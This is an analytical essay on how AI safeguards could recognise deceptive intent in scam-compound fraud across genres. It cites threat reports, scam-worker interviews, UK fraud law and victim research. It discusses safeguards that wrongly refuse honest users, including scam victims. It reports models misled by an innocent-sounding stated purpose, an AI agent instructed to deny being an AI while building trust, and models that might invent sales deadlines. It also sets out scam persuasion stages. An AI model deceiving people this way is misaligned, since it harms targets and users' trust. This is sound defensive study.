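# Whether AI refusals can follow deceptive intent when a fraud changes its story

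## How fraud groups switch stories, and how AI models are taught to decline

Online fraud is now an industry with offices, shifts and managers. Much of it runs from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups keep hundreds of workers, many of them trafficked, who chat with strangers to get them to send money. *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, gives a US government estimate that Americans lost at least $10 billion to these operations in 2024. The workers often write in languages they do not speak, which AI language models such as ChatGPT have made easy. The companies that build these models forbid their use for fraud and try to make them decline to help with it. This is difficult partly because a group that runs one kind of fraud often runs several.

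OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which the maker of ChatGPT published on July 31, describes such a group. After a lead from WhatsApp, the company banned a network of accounts that was probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city with a long record of scam compounds. The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation frauds at the same time. The kind of story a fraud tells is its genre, and the set of genres that one group runs at once and can swap is its fraud portfolio. This group's portfolio looked roughly like this:

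| Genre | False identity | What moves the target | Pretext for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A trading expert | Guaranteed, risk-free returns | A stake in a fake investment |
| Romance | A dating partner | Affection | Often a cryptocurrency or gold investment |
| Gambling | An agent of a betting platform | A bonus that expires soon | A deposit to unlock winnings |
| Police impersonation | A law enforcement officer | An accusation of a serious crime | A fine |

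Some operators mixed romance and investment fraud. They built a relationship under a dating persona and only then brought up cryptocurrency or gold. This blend, known as romance-baiting, follows weeks of companionship with a fake investment. OpenAI adds that its investigators routinely see groups move between types of fraud, using whichever story they expect to work. It gives no figures for how often this happens, and it describes different users working on different stories rather than one user changing story halfway, so any single account may show only some of the group's stories.

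The fraud groups used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram, produce promotional material, and make pictures of forged passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and gambling screens. They also used it for office work, including staff announcements and records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines.

OpenAI says the pattern of deception stayed the same as the narratives varied. Users across the network posed as people who did not exist, supported the false identities with forged documents, put emotional pressure on targets, and asked for money and a screenshot proving that the target had sent it. The investigators who made this judgement already knew that the accounts were connected and could compare the dating profile with the forged police notice and the demand for payment. A model that receives a single request has neither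 that knowledge nor the other material to compare. The operators' own messages suggest hundreds of targets and individual losses of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI's investigators divide the common fraud pattern into a ping, a zing and a sting, which they describe most fully in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). The ping is content that catches a target's attention, such as a cold text message, a fake recruitment offer or a social media advertisement. The zing stirs a strong emotion that makes the target easier to manipulate, such as attraction, excitement about a deal, fear of missing out, or alarm over a supposed legal problem. The sting is the attempt to get the money, and the reasons given for payment vary widely.

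The ping, zing and sting are persuasion stages, or steps in moving a target towards loss. The ping is contact, the sting is extraction, and the zing roughly corresponds to trust-building. In a romance scam, the zing is weeks of attentive conversation. A false police notice uses fear instead, and the target has to believe the sender but need not like or know them. OpenAI notes that the zing sometimes appears in the same message as the ping, so a fast scam can go through both stages in a few lines, while a slow one takes a month.

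The shorthand also has no separate word for repeat extraction, or taking more money from someone who has already paid. This is common in OpenAI's February cases. One network, very likely in Cambodia, posed as a dating service for Indonesian men and charged them for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks", then invented settlements and verification deposits to justify a final large payment. Another posed as law firms and US authorities that could recover money for fraud victims, then asked those victims for fees in advance. Research on victims divides the process into more stages than OpenAI does, but the three words are enough to describe what the four genres in Poipet had in common.

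### What the workers ask for

OpenAI can describe only the accounts it caught, but *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with people who had worked in romance-baiting operations. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 of them: 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior or specialised roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was used in daily operations, and 30 described instructions to reach it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

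Gressel and colleagues classed three uses of AI models as routine, meaning that they came up in at least three quarters of the interviews. Workers pasted in a rough draft and asked for a more polished tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. They translated messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. They also pasted in the target's recent messages, or the whole chat, and asked for a reply. Automation came up in under 35% of the interviews. Examples included machine-made variations on an opening greeting, shared libraries of instructions that had worked well, and trials in which one worker used a model to answer several targets at once. The insiders said uptake was slow because trafficked labour still cost less than automated access to a model.

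Most of the labour goes into the early stages. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, which Gressel and colleagues mapped from insiders' accounts and floor plans, 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building. The remaining 13% were upper management, who handled extraction along with strategy, laundering and technical systems. People have since repeated the 87% as a figure for the whole trade, partly because the paper's own abstract words it that way, but it comes from that one division. The evidence for the split of duties is broader, since interviewees across all 145 accounts said that junior workers hand a target over to senior specialists once the target is ready to pay.

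This is a problem for safeguards, because if extraction happens elsewhere, the account that asks for help with the friendly messages may never contain a demand for money. But in OpenAI's cases, operators in Poipet and in both February networks did bring payment demands to ChatGPT, often for translation. The two findings can both be true, since a senior operator may refuse to leave the decisive conversation to a machine but still need one to translate it into Indonesian. Both samples are also skewed. The interviews cover romance-baiting and draw heavily on survivors of low-level work, while the networks that a company manages to ban are presumably those that left the clearest traces, such as demands for money. Neither source is enough to establish how often the extraction stage never reaches a model.

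An older case shows what the traffic looks like line by line. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that mostly translated short pieces of chat between Chinese and Japanese or English. The investigators reconstructed the route that a target travelled:

1. The operator replied to the target's public posts, most often about golf.
2. Short, conversational exchanges followed, probably by direct message.
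3. Within days the operator suggested a more private messaging app.
4. The messages grew affectionate, with excuses whenever the target asked for photographs.
5. The operator boasted of profits from online investment and offered to guide the target through it.
6. The operator urged the target to move money into a trading app, and met every attempted withdrawal with an excuse, such as an unpaid fee.

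Almost any single request from the first four steps could come from an honest person. People who live abroad translate golf talk, couples who met online translate endearments, and many people prefer to chat on another app. The accounts also gave the model biographies of the invented woman, including her job, education and hobbies, as a novelist might. The biographies typically mentioned that she dabbled in online investment, a detail that is significant only to a reader who knows what happens at step five. The conversation does not turn to money until then, and by that point the model may have translated hundreds of harmless lines.

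OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), which covers networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, reports that most of the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT involved relatively simple tasks like translation. It also reports that the groups fitted AI into their existing playbooks, mainly to work faster and at larger scale. An effective refusal would therefore slow a group down and limit the languages it can use, but would not by itself put it out of business.

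Some operators use AI models through other software and never open a chatbot. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that works on global security, examined software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. It found one product that combined four AI translation services covering more than 100 languages and another that managed chats across 15 platforms with automatic replies. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press and FRONTLINE investigation, traces such tools chiefly to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It follows Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He said that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, and his records show some 50,000 targets in one month. If such a tool sends each line to the model separately, the model receives only a sentence and a target language.

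Some requests do reveal the fraud. A few users in the February cases identified themselves as scam workers, one by giving "scammer" as an occupation in a request for tax advice. One operation in the 2025 account had ChatGPT translate, in a single block, a group chat in which an "investment expert" and several "investors" of varying confidence discussed trading. Such a request points to fraud because real investors would write their own messages. But a safeguard that caught only requests this revealing would miss most of the daily work that the insiders describe.

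### Refusal training and classifiers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using the company's services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", whatever the story. They also ban one subject, real-money gambling. A model might therefore decline to write for a fake betting platform because the text concerns betting, without detecting the fraud. That refusal would not help when the same group switched to romance scams.

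OpenAI says it enforces rules of this kind with measures that include refusals trained into the model, separate safety classifiers, and later detection work by investigators. Other developers combine similar measures. The first two matter most here because they can act before the user gets an answer.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline some requests or to limit its help. A model first learns language from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on example requests, rewarding the response they want for each, which can be a full answer, a refusal, or general advice without the dangerous part. The finished model has learned a tendency from these examples, not a list of banned topics, and that tendency may be tied to something the developers did not intend, such as the vocabulary of the frauds they happened to include. Training now also covers requests that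 do not state their purpose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when working as an agent, responds more safely to requests for help with fraud than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that the improvements extend to severe cases where the danger comes from the surrounding context rather than an explicit request.

A classifier is a model, separate from the one that answers users, that labels text as violating a rule or not. It reads a request, a reply or a longer stretch of conversation and returns a label or a score. The company then decides what to do, such as blocking the answer, sending the case to a human reviewer or closing the account. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, a developer supplies a written policy and the model judges content against it. Because the classifier is separate, a company can replace it without retraining the model that answers. It can still fail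 for much the same reason as refusal training, and the commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tested caught no romance-baiting.

Two measures show how well either safeguard works. Recall is the share of real frauds it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to translate a message, and 20 of them are running a fraud. If a safeguard flags 15 of the 20, its recall is 75%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 honest users, its false positive rate is 5%. Even with a false positive rate of 5%, 49 of the 64 people it flags are honest.

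Some of those honest users would be the people the safeguard is meant to protect. Someone who receives a suspicious message may paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it is genuine, and the prompt then contains the fraudster's exact words. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. A safeguard that reacts to the wording of a fraud and ignores what the user wants done with it will turn away people who are trying to avoid being scammed.

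An overall recall figure can also hide large differences between genres of fraud. Suppose that the 15 frauds caught in the example were all police impersonation and the five missed were all romance. The overall recall of 75% then combines 100% on one genre with zero on the other. If the group moves its remaining staff to romance the following week, recall on its frauds falls to zero, although the safeguard has not changed and the group is as dishonest as before. Adding romance to the training examples would fix that gap, but the group could then switch to job offers or another genre that no developer had yet collected. The pattern OpenAI saw in Poipet suggests that there is something more stable to learn, but investigators saw it across the whole network, while a safeguard usually receives only a few lines of friendly chat. What could it learn from those lines that would still work when the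 genre changes?

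## Defining deceptive intent without reference to the story

A safeguard that has to handle fraud genres no developer has collected needs a definition of fraud that doesn't depend on genre. English criminal law once had a similar problem. By 2002 it had eight deception offences, each covering a particular thing an offender might obtain, such as property, services or a money transfer. *Fraud* (2002), a report by the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to English law, describes how defendants exploited the gaps between these offences. In the 1996 case of Preddy, the defendants had lied on mortgage applications. The House of Lords, then the highest court, reluctantly held that they had not obtained property belonging to another, because the credit in their bank accounts had never belonged to the lender. The report cites Lord Hardwicke, a judge who wrote in 1759 that a court which defined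 the species of fraud would be "perpetually eluded by new schemes".

The Commission also rejected the opposite extreme, a general offence of dishonesty. Such an offence would leave each jury to decide what counted as criminal and would give people little warning of what was prohibited. A safeguard policy that prohibited "anything dishonest" would have the same fault, since every reviewer and model would apply it differently.

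### The elements of fraud by false representation

Under section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone loss or a risk of loss. For a representation to count as false, it must be untrue or misleading, and its maker must know that this is, or might be, the case. All four genres from the Poipet portfolio fit this definition.

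| Element | Romance | Investment | Gambling | Police fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False representation | The suitor exists and is in love | The adviser is an expert and the profit is certain | The platform is genuine and holds winnings for the target | The sender is an officer and the target has broken the law |
| Knowledge | The operator works from an invented profile | The operator knows that nobody will invest the money | The operator knows that there are no winnings | The operator knows that there is no case |
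| Dishonesty | Feigning love to get money | Selling a stake in nothing | Charging a fee to release money that does not exist | Using fear of arrest to collect a fine nobody owes |
| Intended gain or loss | Gifts, loans or a later "investment" | The stake | The deposit | The fine |

A representation can be express or implied, and it can concern fact, law or a state of mind. Representations about a state of mind matter most in romance fraud, where the central lie is about what the fraudster feels.

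The UK Supreme Court set the current test for dishonesty in Ivey v Genting (2017), a case about cheating at gambling. A court first establishes what the person actually knew or believed about the facts. It then asks whether the conduct was honest by the standards of ordinary decent people. Conduct that falls short is dishonest even if the person didn't realise it did. The frauds in the table are obviously dishonest, so this element matters mainly in borderline cases.

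The gain or loss must be in money or other property, but it can be temporary. A gain includes keeping what one already has, so the definition still covers an operator who invents a reason to refuse a withdrawal. The gain need not occur. The Home Office's explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) add that when someone misuses a credit card, it does not matter whether the shopkeeper was deceived. *The industrialisation of fraud* (Collins, 2026) accordingly describes fraud in law as a process, not a result. That suits a safeguard, which must operate before the target replies and seldom receives information about the outcome.

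The law covers only money and property, which is slightly too narrow for this purpose. Collins argues that personal data is now so valuable to fraudsters that it should be central to an account of fraud's purposes. A safeguard can therefore count bank details, passwords and identity documents as gains when they give access to someone's money.

With that addition, a safeguard can apply the same test to any genre. Someone has deceptive intent if they are trying to make another person believe something they themselves know is, or might be, false, in order to get that person's money, property or access to either, or to cause that person such a loss.

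Some evidence suggests that the legal definition has lasted. Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026), a law firm's summary of an independent review published in July 2026, reports that the Act still covers the vast majority of new forms of fraud, and that most trials are still decided on dishonesty and intent. The UK government's AI Security Institute has already used section 2 to test AI models. Mai, Gausen and colleagues chose it for *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) because it focuses on actions and intent, which change less than criminals' methods.

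### Genre, stage and act

Fraud policies often fail to distinguish between the genre of the fraud, the stage of persuasion, and the act the user wants the model to perform, such as translating, drafting, editing, making an image or explaining. A rule against "romance scams" covers a genre, one against pressing people for payment covers a stage, and one against forging documents covers an act.

Each can change while the others stay the same. An operator may ask for a translation of an affectionate message today and of a payment demand next week, which changes the stage. A colleague may ask for a translation of a police notice, which changes the genre. None of these descriptions shows whether anyone is being dishonest, because honest people also translate love letters, invoices and letters from the police. A request for a forged passport is stronger evidence, since forged passports have few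 innocent uses, but fraud groups ask most often for translation, which almost always has an innocent use.

Some requests support a fraud without belonging to any persuasion stage. Mai and colleagues divide the offender's work into planning, researching targets, falsifying identities and documents, engaging with targets, avoiding detection, and scaling up. All four persuasion stages happen during engagement, and the rest is preparation that the target never sees.

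Sections 6 and 7 of the Fraud Act cover preparation separately, making it an offence to possess, make or supply an "article" for use in fraud. An article can be electronic data. The Home Office gives the example of a computer file of draft letters for an advance-fee fraud, in which the target pays up front for a benefit that never arrives. These offences are closer than section 2 to what most operators do with a chatbot, which is mainly to prepare material for deceiving someone else rather than to deceive the model.

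### Whose intent

When a lone fraudster asks for a message and then sends it, the person typing has the deceptive intent. In a scam compound, the person typing and the person with the intent may be different people. A manager chooses the genre and the targets, and a worker, who may have been trafficked, pastes in the text. The law covers a similar situation. Under the case law that the Home Office expects courts to apply to section 6, a person who holds an article can be guilty if they intend someone else to use it.

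A coerced worker usually knows that the messages are false. Whether the worker deserves punishment doesn't affect whether a model should write them, since the target loses the same money either way. But the worker may also need help. OpenAI found conversations in the Poipet network that referred to apparent detention, escape attempts and the criminal liability of people forced to run scams. A request for advice on getting out has no deceptive intent, even if it comes from an account that has translated payment demands all morning. Refusing it because of the account's history would fail someone who may also be a victim.

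Collins describes networks of enablers who may not know what purpose they serve, and places them outside the core meaning of fraud because they lack that knowledge. A freelancer hired by a fraud group to translate chat messages could be one of these enablers. The deceptive intent then belongs to the client, and the safeguard should avoid helping the client but doesn't need to accuse the translator.

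The model can also talk to the target directly. If a group connects it to a messaging app and gives it a suitor's persona, the messages can go out without a human reading them. The group still has the deceptive intent, and the knowledge element can apply to the information the model has received. If its instructions describe the persona as invented, the model has the information it needs to avoid assuring the target that the persona is real. A model told by an honest business to maximise sales could also make up a deadline or a discount. No person would have intended that lie, so a developer has to judge the model's own statements. Researchers have had models play sellers and judge their own honesty, but it is preferable not to rely on a model's account of what it said.

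### Signs that stand in for intent

Nobody observes intent directly. Courts, investigators and safeguards all work from signs of it, and five are especially useful because they do not depend on the genre:

- **A stated purpose.** Some users say that they want to cheat someone. This is strong evidence when it appears, but a user can leave it out or replace it with a respectable purpose.
- **A false identity.** The user presents an invented person to the target as real, or claims a job or an official position that they do not hold.
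- **Facts that the user knows to be untrue.** Earlier in the conversation the user has said, for example, that there is no trading account, and now wants a message about its profits.
- **A payment with nothing behind it.** The target pays a fine, a deposit or, as OpenAI also saw in Poipet, an activation fee, and gets nothing real in return.
- **Secrecy asked of the target.** Operators in the same network told targets to keep their conversations secret. This cuts the target off from anyone who might recognise the fraud, although people also ask for secrecy when planning a surprise party or an affair.

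Mai and colleagues gave 14 models the same requests about romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft, once with an openly criminal purpose and once with an innocent-sounding one. The innocent version raised predicted scores by 0.86 points on average, on a six-point scale of how usable the answers were to a criminal. Most answers still scored low, but they depended partly on the stated purpose, the one sign a fraudster can change without effort. The gap was smaller for romance and boss scams than for identity theft, which involved more technical requests. The researchers attribute this to the boundary between legitimate and harmful requests being less clear in social manipulation.

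The other signs are harder to fake but are seldom enough alone. A false identity combined with a payment that buys nothing is much stronger evidence than either by itself, because the identity creates the false belief and the payment provides the intended gain.

### What it means to track intent

A safeguard tracks deceptive intent if it declines requests made with that intent, whatever the genre, and helps people who use the same genre honestly. A refusal rate cannot show whether a safeguard meets either condition.

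Suppose a developer tests two safeguards on 200 requests, 50 in each of four genres, with half of each group deceptive and half honest. One safeguard refuses every request about gambling and police fines and allows every request about romance and investment. The other refuses every deceptive request and allows every honest one. Both refuse 50% of requests, but only the second tracks intent. Testing only deceptive requests would not fix this, because a safeguard that refused everything would get a perfect score.

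The developer therefore needs separate results for deceptive and honest requests within each genre. These results can still mislead if the deceptive requests are blunter or longer than the honest ones, since the safeguard may be reacting to that difference. A better test uses matched pairs of cases with the same story and wording that differ only in whether someone is being deceived. For example, two users ask for help with the same affectionate message to someone they met online. One has described their own life truthfully, and the other has said that the person in the profile does not exist and that the recipient will soon be asked for money.

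*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this principle, with fraud as one of seven areas of harm. It has 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Averaged over all answers, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were about equally safe. But GPT-5.4 did better when a set counted as safe only if all three answers were safe, a measure that, unlike the average, depends on how failures are distributed across sets.

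The stricter count measures only part of tracking intent, since a model that refused everything would pass it. Uppaal and colleagues therefore also scored helpfulness from 0 to 1, giving unsafe answers zero. When they took the lower of the benign and ambiguous scores in each set, the average across models was 0.44. Models were more consistently safe when users asked for plans and procedures than when they asked for explanations or troubleshooting. The test was not designed to show whether a model treats a romance scam and a fake police notice alike.

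A model can also fail to refuse for more than one reason. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip some of their internal computation, trained simple detectors on a model's internal state at each layer. The detectors could identify harmful intent before the model's final behaviour was determined, and changes to later computation could still reverse a refusal. A model that helps a fraudster may therefore have represented the harmful intent internally without refusing, and fixing this is different from fixing a failure to recognise the intent. The detectors measure how the model represents a request, so they cannot establish what the user actually intends.

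Tracking also depends on what the safeguard can read. If two users send the same line and nothing else, no safeguard can treat them differently except by chance. A fair matched pair has to include some evidence of the difference in intent, even if it appears 30 messages earlier.

### Hard cases

Difficult cases usually lack one element of the definition. A novelist's con man may write a letter that would work on a real victim, but the novelist's readers know that he is invented, so nobody is being deceived. Fraudsters can claim to be novelists, but they tend to need things a novel doesn't. A chapter may require one persuasive letter, but it has little use for 40 versions in Indonesian with a space for the recipient's name.

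Fraud-awareness training is harder, because a training email may be identical to a fraudulent one. A bank may send its own staff a fake phishing email without warning, and some of them will briefly believe it. The bank deceives them but does not intend to take their money or cause them a loss. If there is no evidence of who will receive the email or where its links lead, the AI can still provide an example with the warning signs marked, which teaches staff what to look for and is harder to use on a target.

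Dating advice and pseudonyms also lack the intended gain. Someone who asks a model to make a dull profile sound livelier, or who lies about their height, may disappoint a date but is not trying to get the date's money. A person who hides their real name from a former partner makes a false representation to stay safe. Section 2 requires an intention to gain *by making the representation*, so a false name alone is not enough. This changes if the person uses the invented identity to obtain a loan, because the lender is then relying on the lie.

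Hard selling aims at a gain, so the question is whether it also involves a falsehood. The Law Commission observed that commercial life revolves around the pursuit of gain and that others may lose by it, which is legitimate without dishonesty. A betting company may press customers to claim a bonus by Friday if the bonus exists and really does expire then. If there is no bonus, or the deadline moves each time the customer hesitates, the company is using a lie to apply the same pressure. Exaggeration is less clear. Collins suggests that people now expect some untruth online, and asks whether younger people would think it dishonest for an influencer to overstate their number of followers. A safeguard can test whether the false part is what makes the customer pay, and should not treat all enthusiastic advertising as fraud.

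A translator who sees half a conversation may lack the knowledge, because the messages might be affectionate while the replies and any talk of money are elsewhere. Under the Act's words "or might be", a translator who has begun to suspect that the messages are false is in a different position from one who has no reason to. A model with the same half is in much the same position, and nobody may be able to tell yet whether there is deceptive intent. A safeguard that has to label every line as fraud or not fraud will then have to guess.

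### Whether text is enough

A critic could accept all of this and still object that the definition is useless in practice. A safeguard receives only text, and a careful fraudster and an honest user can write exactly the same words. A system that appears to detect intent must therefore be reacting to topic, tone or clumsiness. It will catch careless fraudsters and refuse honest people who write like them, but it will miss careful fraudsters.

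The usual reply is that courts cannot read minds either, so they infer intent from conduct. A Law Gazette report of the Ivey case explains that when a defendant claims to have believed something, the reasonableness of the belief is evidence of whether they held it. A defence barrister's guide, *The Fraud Act 2006*, gives the example of an elderly person who has paid far more for gardening than it was worth. A jury may infer that the gardener misrepresented its value, even with no direct evidence of what he said. OpenAI's investigators drew the same kind of inference in Poipet. Developers can also train classifiers to state a user's underlying intent. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which separates what a user literally asks for from any hidden purpose, found that this training improved the classifiers' labelling.

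This reply shows that intent can be inferred from conduct, but not that a safeguard sees enough conduct to infer it. The jury in the gardening case knows the price and can find out what the work was worth. It hears from both sides and has days to decide. A safeguard often has a few lines from one side and a second or two. It can act on weaker evidence than a court because declining to translate a message is far less serious than imprisonment. But it also judges vastly more people, most of them honest, and wrongly refusing them does harm.

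The objection is therefore right about isolated lines but too pessimistic about longer records. A group can run its fraud without stating a purpose or asking for secrecy, but it still needs a false belief and a payment that the belief is meant to produce. These are better signs for a safeguard to look for, in any genre. However, the group can keep them from the model by leaving the payment to a manager who uses a different AI account or none.

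## Deciding which stages of persuasion carry the harm

If the payment demand may never reach the model, a developer needs to know how much of the harm depends on the messages that do. A stage of persuasion can make the loss possible, be the point when the target pays, or cause injury that outlasts the fraud. In romance-baiting these are largely different stages, so a safeguard aimed at one may have little effect on the others.

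### Six ways to divide a fraud

The psychologist Monica Whitty, who did much of the early research on romance fraud, described its stages, which *Romance Scams* (Chuang, 2021) summarises. The criminal sets up a false profile, grooms the target through months of intense communication, and then carries out the sting, inventing reasons to ask for money.

*We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) develops a scale of how easily people are persuaded and describes two other models. The fraud researcher Doug Shadel divided the offender's work into the front (exciting the target about large gains), the drive (developing the relationship), the close (taking the money) and the load (repeating the fraud on the same person). David Modic and Stephen Lea instead followed the target, who finds the offer plausible, responds to the fraudster, and then loses money or something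 else of value.

The most detailed model is a crime script, which breaks a crime into scenes and lists what offenders may do in each. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) draws on 50 studies to build a nine-scene script for romance scams. *Hello, is this Anna?* (Oak and Shafiq, 2025) uses interviews with 26 victims of romance-baiting to divide their experience into seven phases. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed scam workers about their use of AI, call their three stages hook, line and sinker.

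| Model | Contact | Trust-building | Extraction | Repeat extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitty | Profile | Grooming | Sting | No separate stage |
| Shadel | Front | Drive | Close | Load |
| Modic and Lea | Plausibility | Interaction | Loss | No separate stage |
| Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan | Hunt, hook, shift to a private channel | Grooming | Sting, payout | Squeeze, aftermath |
| Gressel and colleagues | Hook | Line | Sinker | Also sinker |
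| Oak and Shafiq | Lure | Bond, bait | Feed | Squeeze, cut, encore |

The fit is rough. The table leaves out the crime script's opening scene, preparation, because the target never sees it. Plausibility, in Modic and Lea's model, is a judgement the target may have to make again at every later step. "Squeeze" means pressure to invest larger sums in Oak and Shafiq, but in the crime script it means blackmail or threats against someone who has stopped paying.

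Stages can also recur. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan describe offenders who go back to grooming when a target questions a request for money. It is therefore safer to assign a message to a stage by its purpose than by when it was sent. An affectionate message sent the day after a payment, for example, may be meant to build trust for the next payment.

### What makes the loss possible

Most of the evidence that trust-building makes the loss possible comes from victims. In Oak and Shafiq's interviews, the bonding phase lasted 3 to 11 months before the fraudster moved on to investment. Sixteen of the 26 interviewees believed they were in a romance, and the others expected a business partner or a mentor. About three quarters had connected with the fraudster on at least one other social network, where the profile matched the story. Seven had spoken to the person by phone and three by video. Most said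 this long period without any request for money led them to lower their guard.

Trust-building continued after the first payment. Participants began with $20 to $125, and the fake platform then showed each of them a gain of two to five times that amount. Three withdrew some money, which convinced them further. The first payment earned the group almost nothing but gave the target what looked like proof.

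However, everyone in this sample had lost money. The interviews include nobody who had the same friendship and declined to invest, so they cannot show how much difference the friendship made. It would help to know what share of people reply to a first contact and what share of those go on to pay. The closest figures come from police-style registration. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan report that the Netherlands registered 494 romance scams in 2023, and that 264 of them (53%) involved a financial loss, averaging nearly €29,000. The 494 cases do not include people who ignored the first message, or who became suspicious and told nobody.

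Fraudsters also cause some of the drop-off. Gressel and colleagues found that operators abandon targets who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) analysed 26 leaked training manuals for romance-baiting. Nearly all the manuals that cover the whole fraud tell workers to find out a target's age, occupation, marital status, and whether they own a home and a car. Someone who drops out early may therefore have seen through the story, or the operators may have abandoned them for having too little money.

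### The week-long trust experiment

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment on trust-building. They enrolled 32 volunteers, of whom 22 finished, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants did not know that one partner was a person and the other an AI agent, which was instructed to deny being an AI. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

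Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks and real victims' chats, but kept to friendly conversation. On the last day, each tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI partner succeeded with 46% of participants (roughly ten people) and the human partner with 18% (roughly four).

Participants also trusted the AI partner more, based on the average of several trust questionnaires (p = 0.007). The evidence was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and weaker for how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.076). Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one described it as a very good listener.

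So people more often followed the request of the partner they trusted more. This is consistent with trust making compliance possible, but the experiment compared two partners and did not test compliance without trust. The AI and the human also differed in other ways, such as how actively they kept the conversation going. Their requests differed too, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may have had more use for the productivity app.

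The sample was small and came mostly from a university community. Participants had agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying on the first day. The human partners had six hours of training, not the months of practice a scam worker has, so the result does not show that AI outperforms experienced fraudsters. Most importantly, the app was free. Installing it resembles a step in real frauds, where the target installs a fake trading app before paying. But a person might install a free app out of politeness and still refuse to send $25, so the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would have paid.

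### When the money goes

Most of the loss comes after the first payment. Oak and Shafiq's participants each lost between $600 and $185,000 in total, and nobody's first payment was above $125. The first payment was therefore at most about a fifth of anyone's loss, and scammers took the rest in later payments.

The fraudsters offered all 26 participants investments with a deadline and a minimum stake, often in the tens of thousands of dollars. They messaged or called several times a day to urge quick action. They advised nine participants to use credit cards, and one participant took out a second mortgage. This period of large investments lasted from one to seven months. When participants tried to withdraw their supposed profits, the platform required 16 of them to pay a fee or tax first, and four paid.

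The fraud could then resume with a different story. Fifteen participants later heard from people posing as police or other officials. Oak and Shafiq report the result inconsistently. In their findings section, they write that all 15 paid between $120 and $1,700 each, but in their discussion they say only that a similar number received such approaches. Eleven also heard from supposed recovery experts, who typically wanted a fee in advance. Someone defrauded through a fake romance can thus be targeted again by a fake detective, whose story is believable because the first fraud really happened.

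Fraudsters can also extract money without demanding it. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built an AI system that poses as a victim and chats with scammers. They note that scammers commonly avoid asking for money and instead lead the target to ask whether they can invest too. The decisive message then reads as the fraudster granting a favour.

### The injury that lasts

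Fraud harms victims psychologically as well as financially. In *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of people's lives after fraud. They concluded that the psychological harm often outlasted the financial problem and was more closely related to manipulation, betrayal and damaged trust than to the size of the loss. In one of these studies, a Spanish survey of 4,425 people, fraud victims had poorer mental health regardless of how much they had lost. An American comparison of 77 people found that fraud victims' distress was similar to that of victims of violent crime.

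Chuang reports from Whitty's interviews that most romance fraud victims found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money. One victim still felt strong affection after seeing a photograph of the real scammer, because she could not imagine anyone but the man in the profile writing those messages. Bai and colleagues include a 20-participant study that is probably the same one, so the two reviews do not independently confirm each other.

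Clinicians have seen similar attachment in a more vulnerable group, people with brain injuries. *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury* (Chew, Ponsford and Gould, 2024) draws on interviews with 20 Australian clinicians and service providers, who described 34 scams against clients with such injuries. Half were romance or friendship scams. Some clients became depressed when the relationship ended, and some went back to the same scammer. One still had not accepted after years that the story was false. Brain injury can impair memory and judgement, so these cases are weak evidence of how common such attachment is among victims in general.

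Other evidence gives the financial loss more weight. For *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*, Balcombe (2025) surveyed 25 victims of an Australian investment fraud and was also one of the victims. Anxiety and depression lasted longest among those with major losses, and passed within a month or two for those satisfied with their bank's attempt to recall the payment. But post-traumatic stress was often still present a year or two later, regardless of the size of the loss. A study of 72 people with catastrophic losses, reviewed by Bai and colleagues, found high rates of psychiatric disorder.

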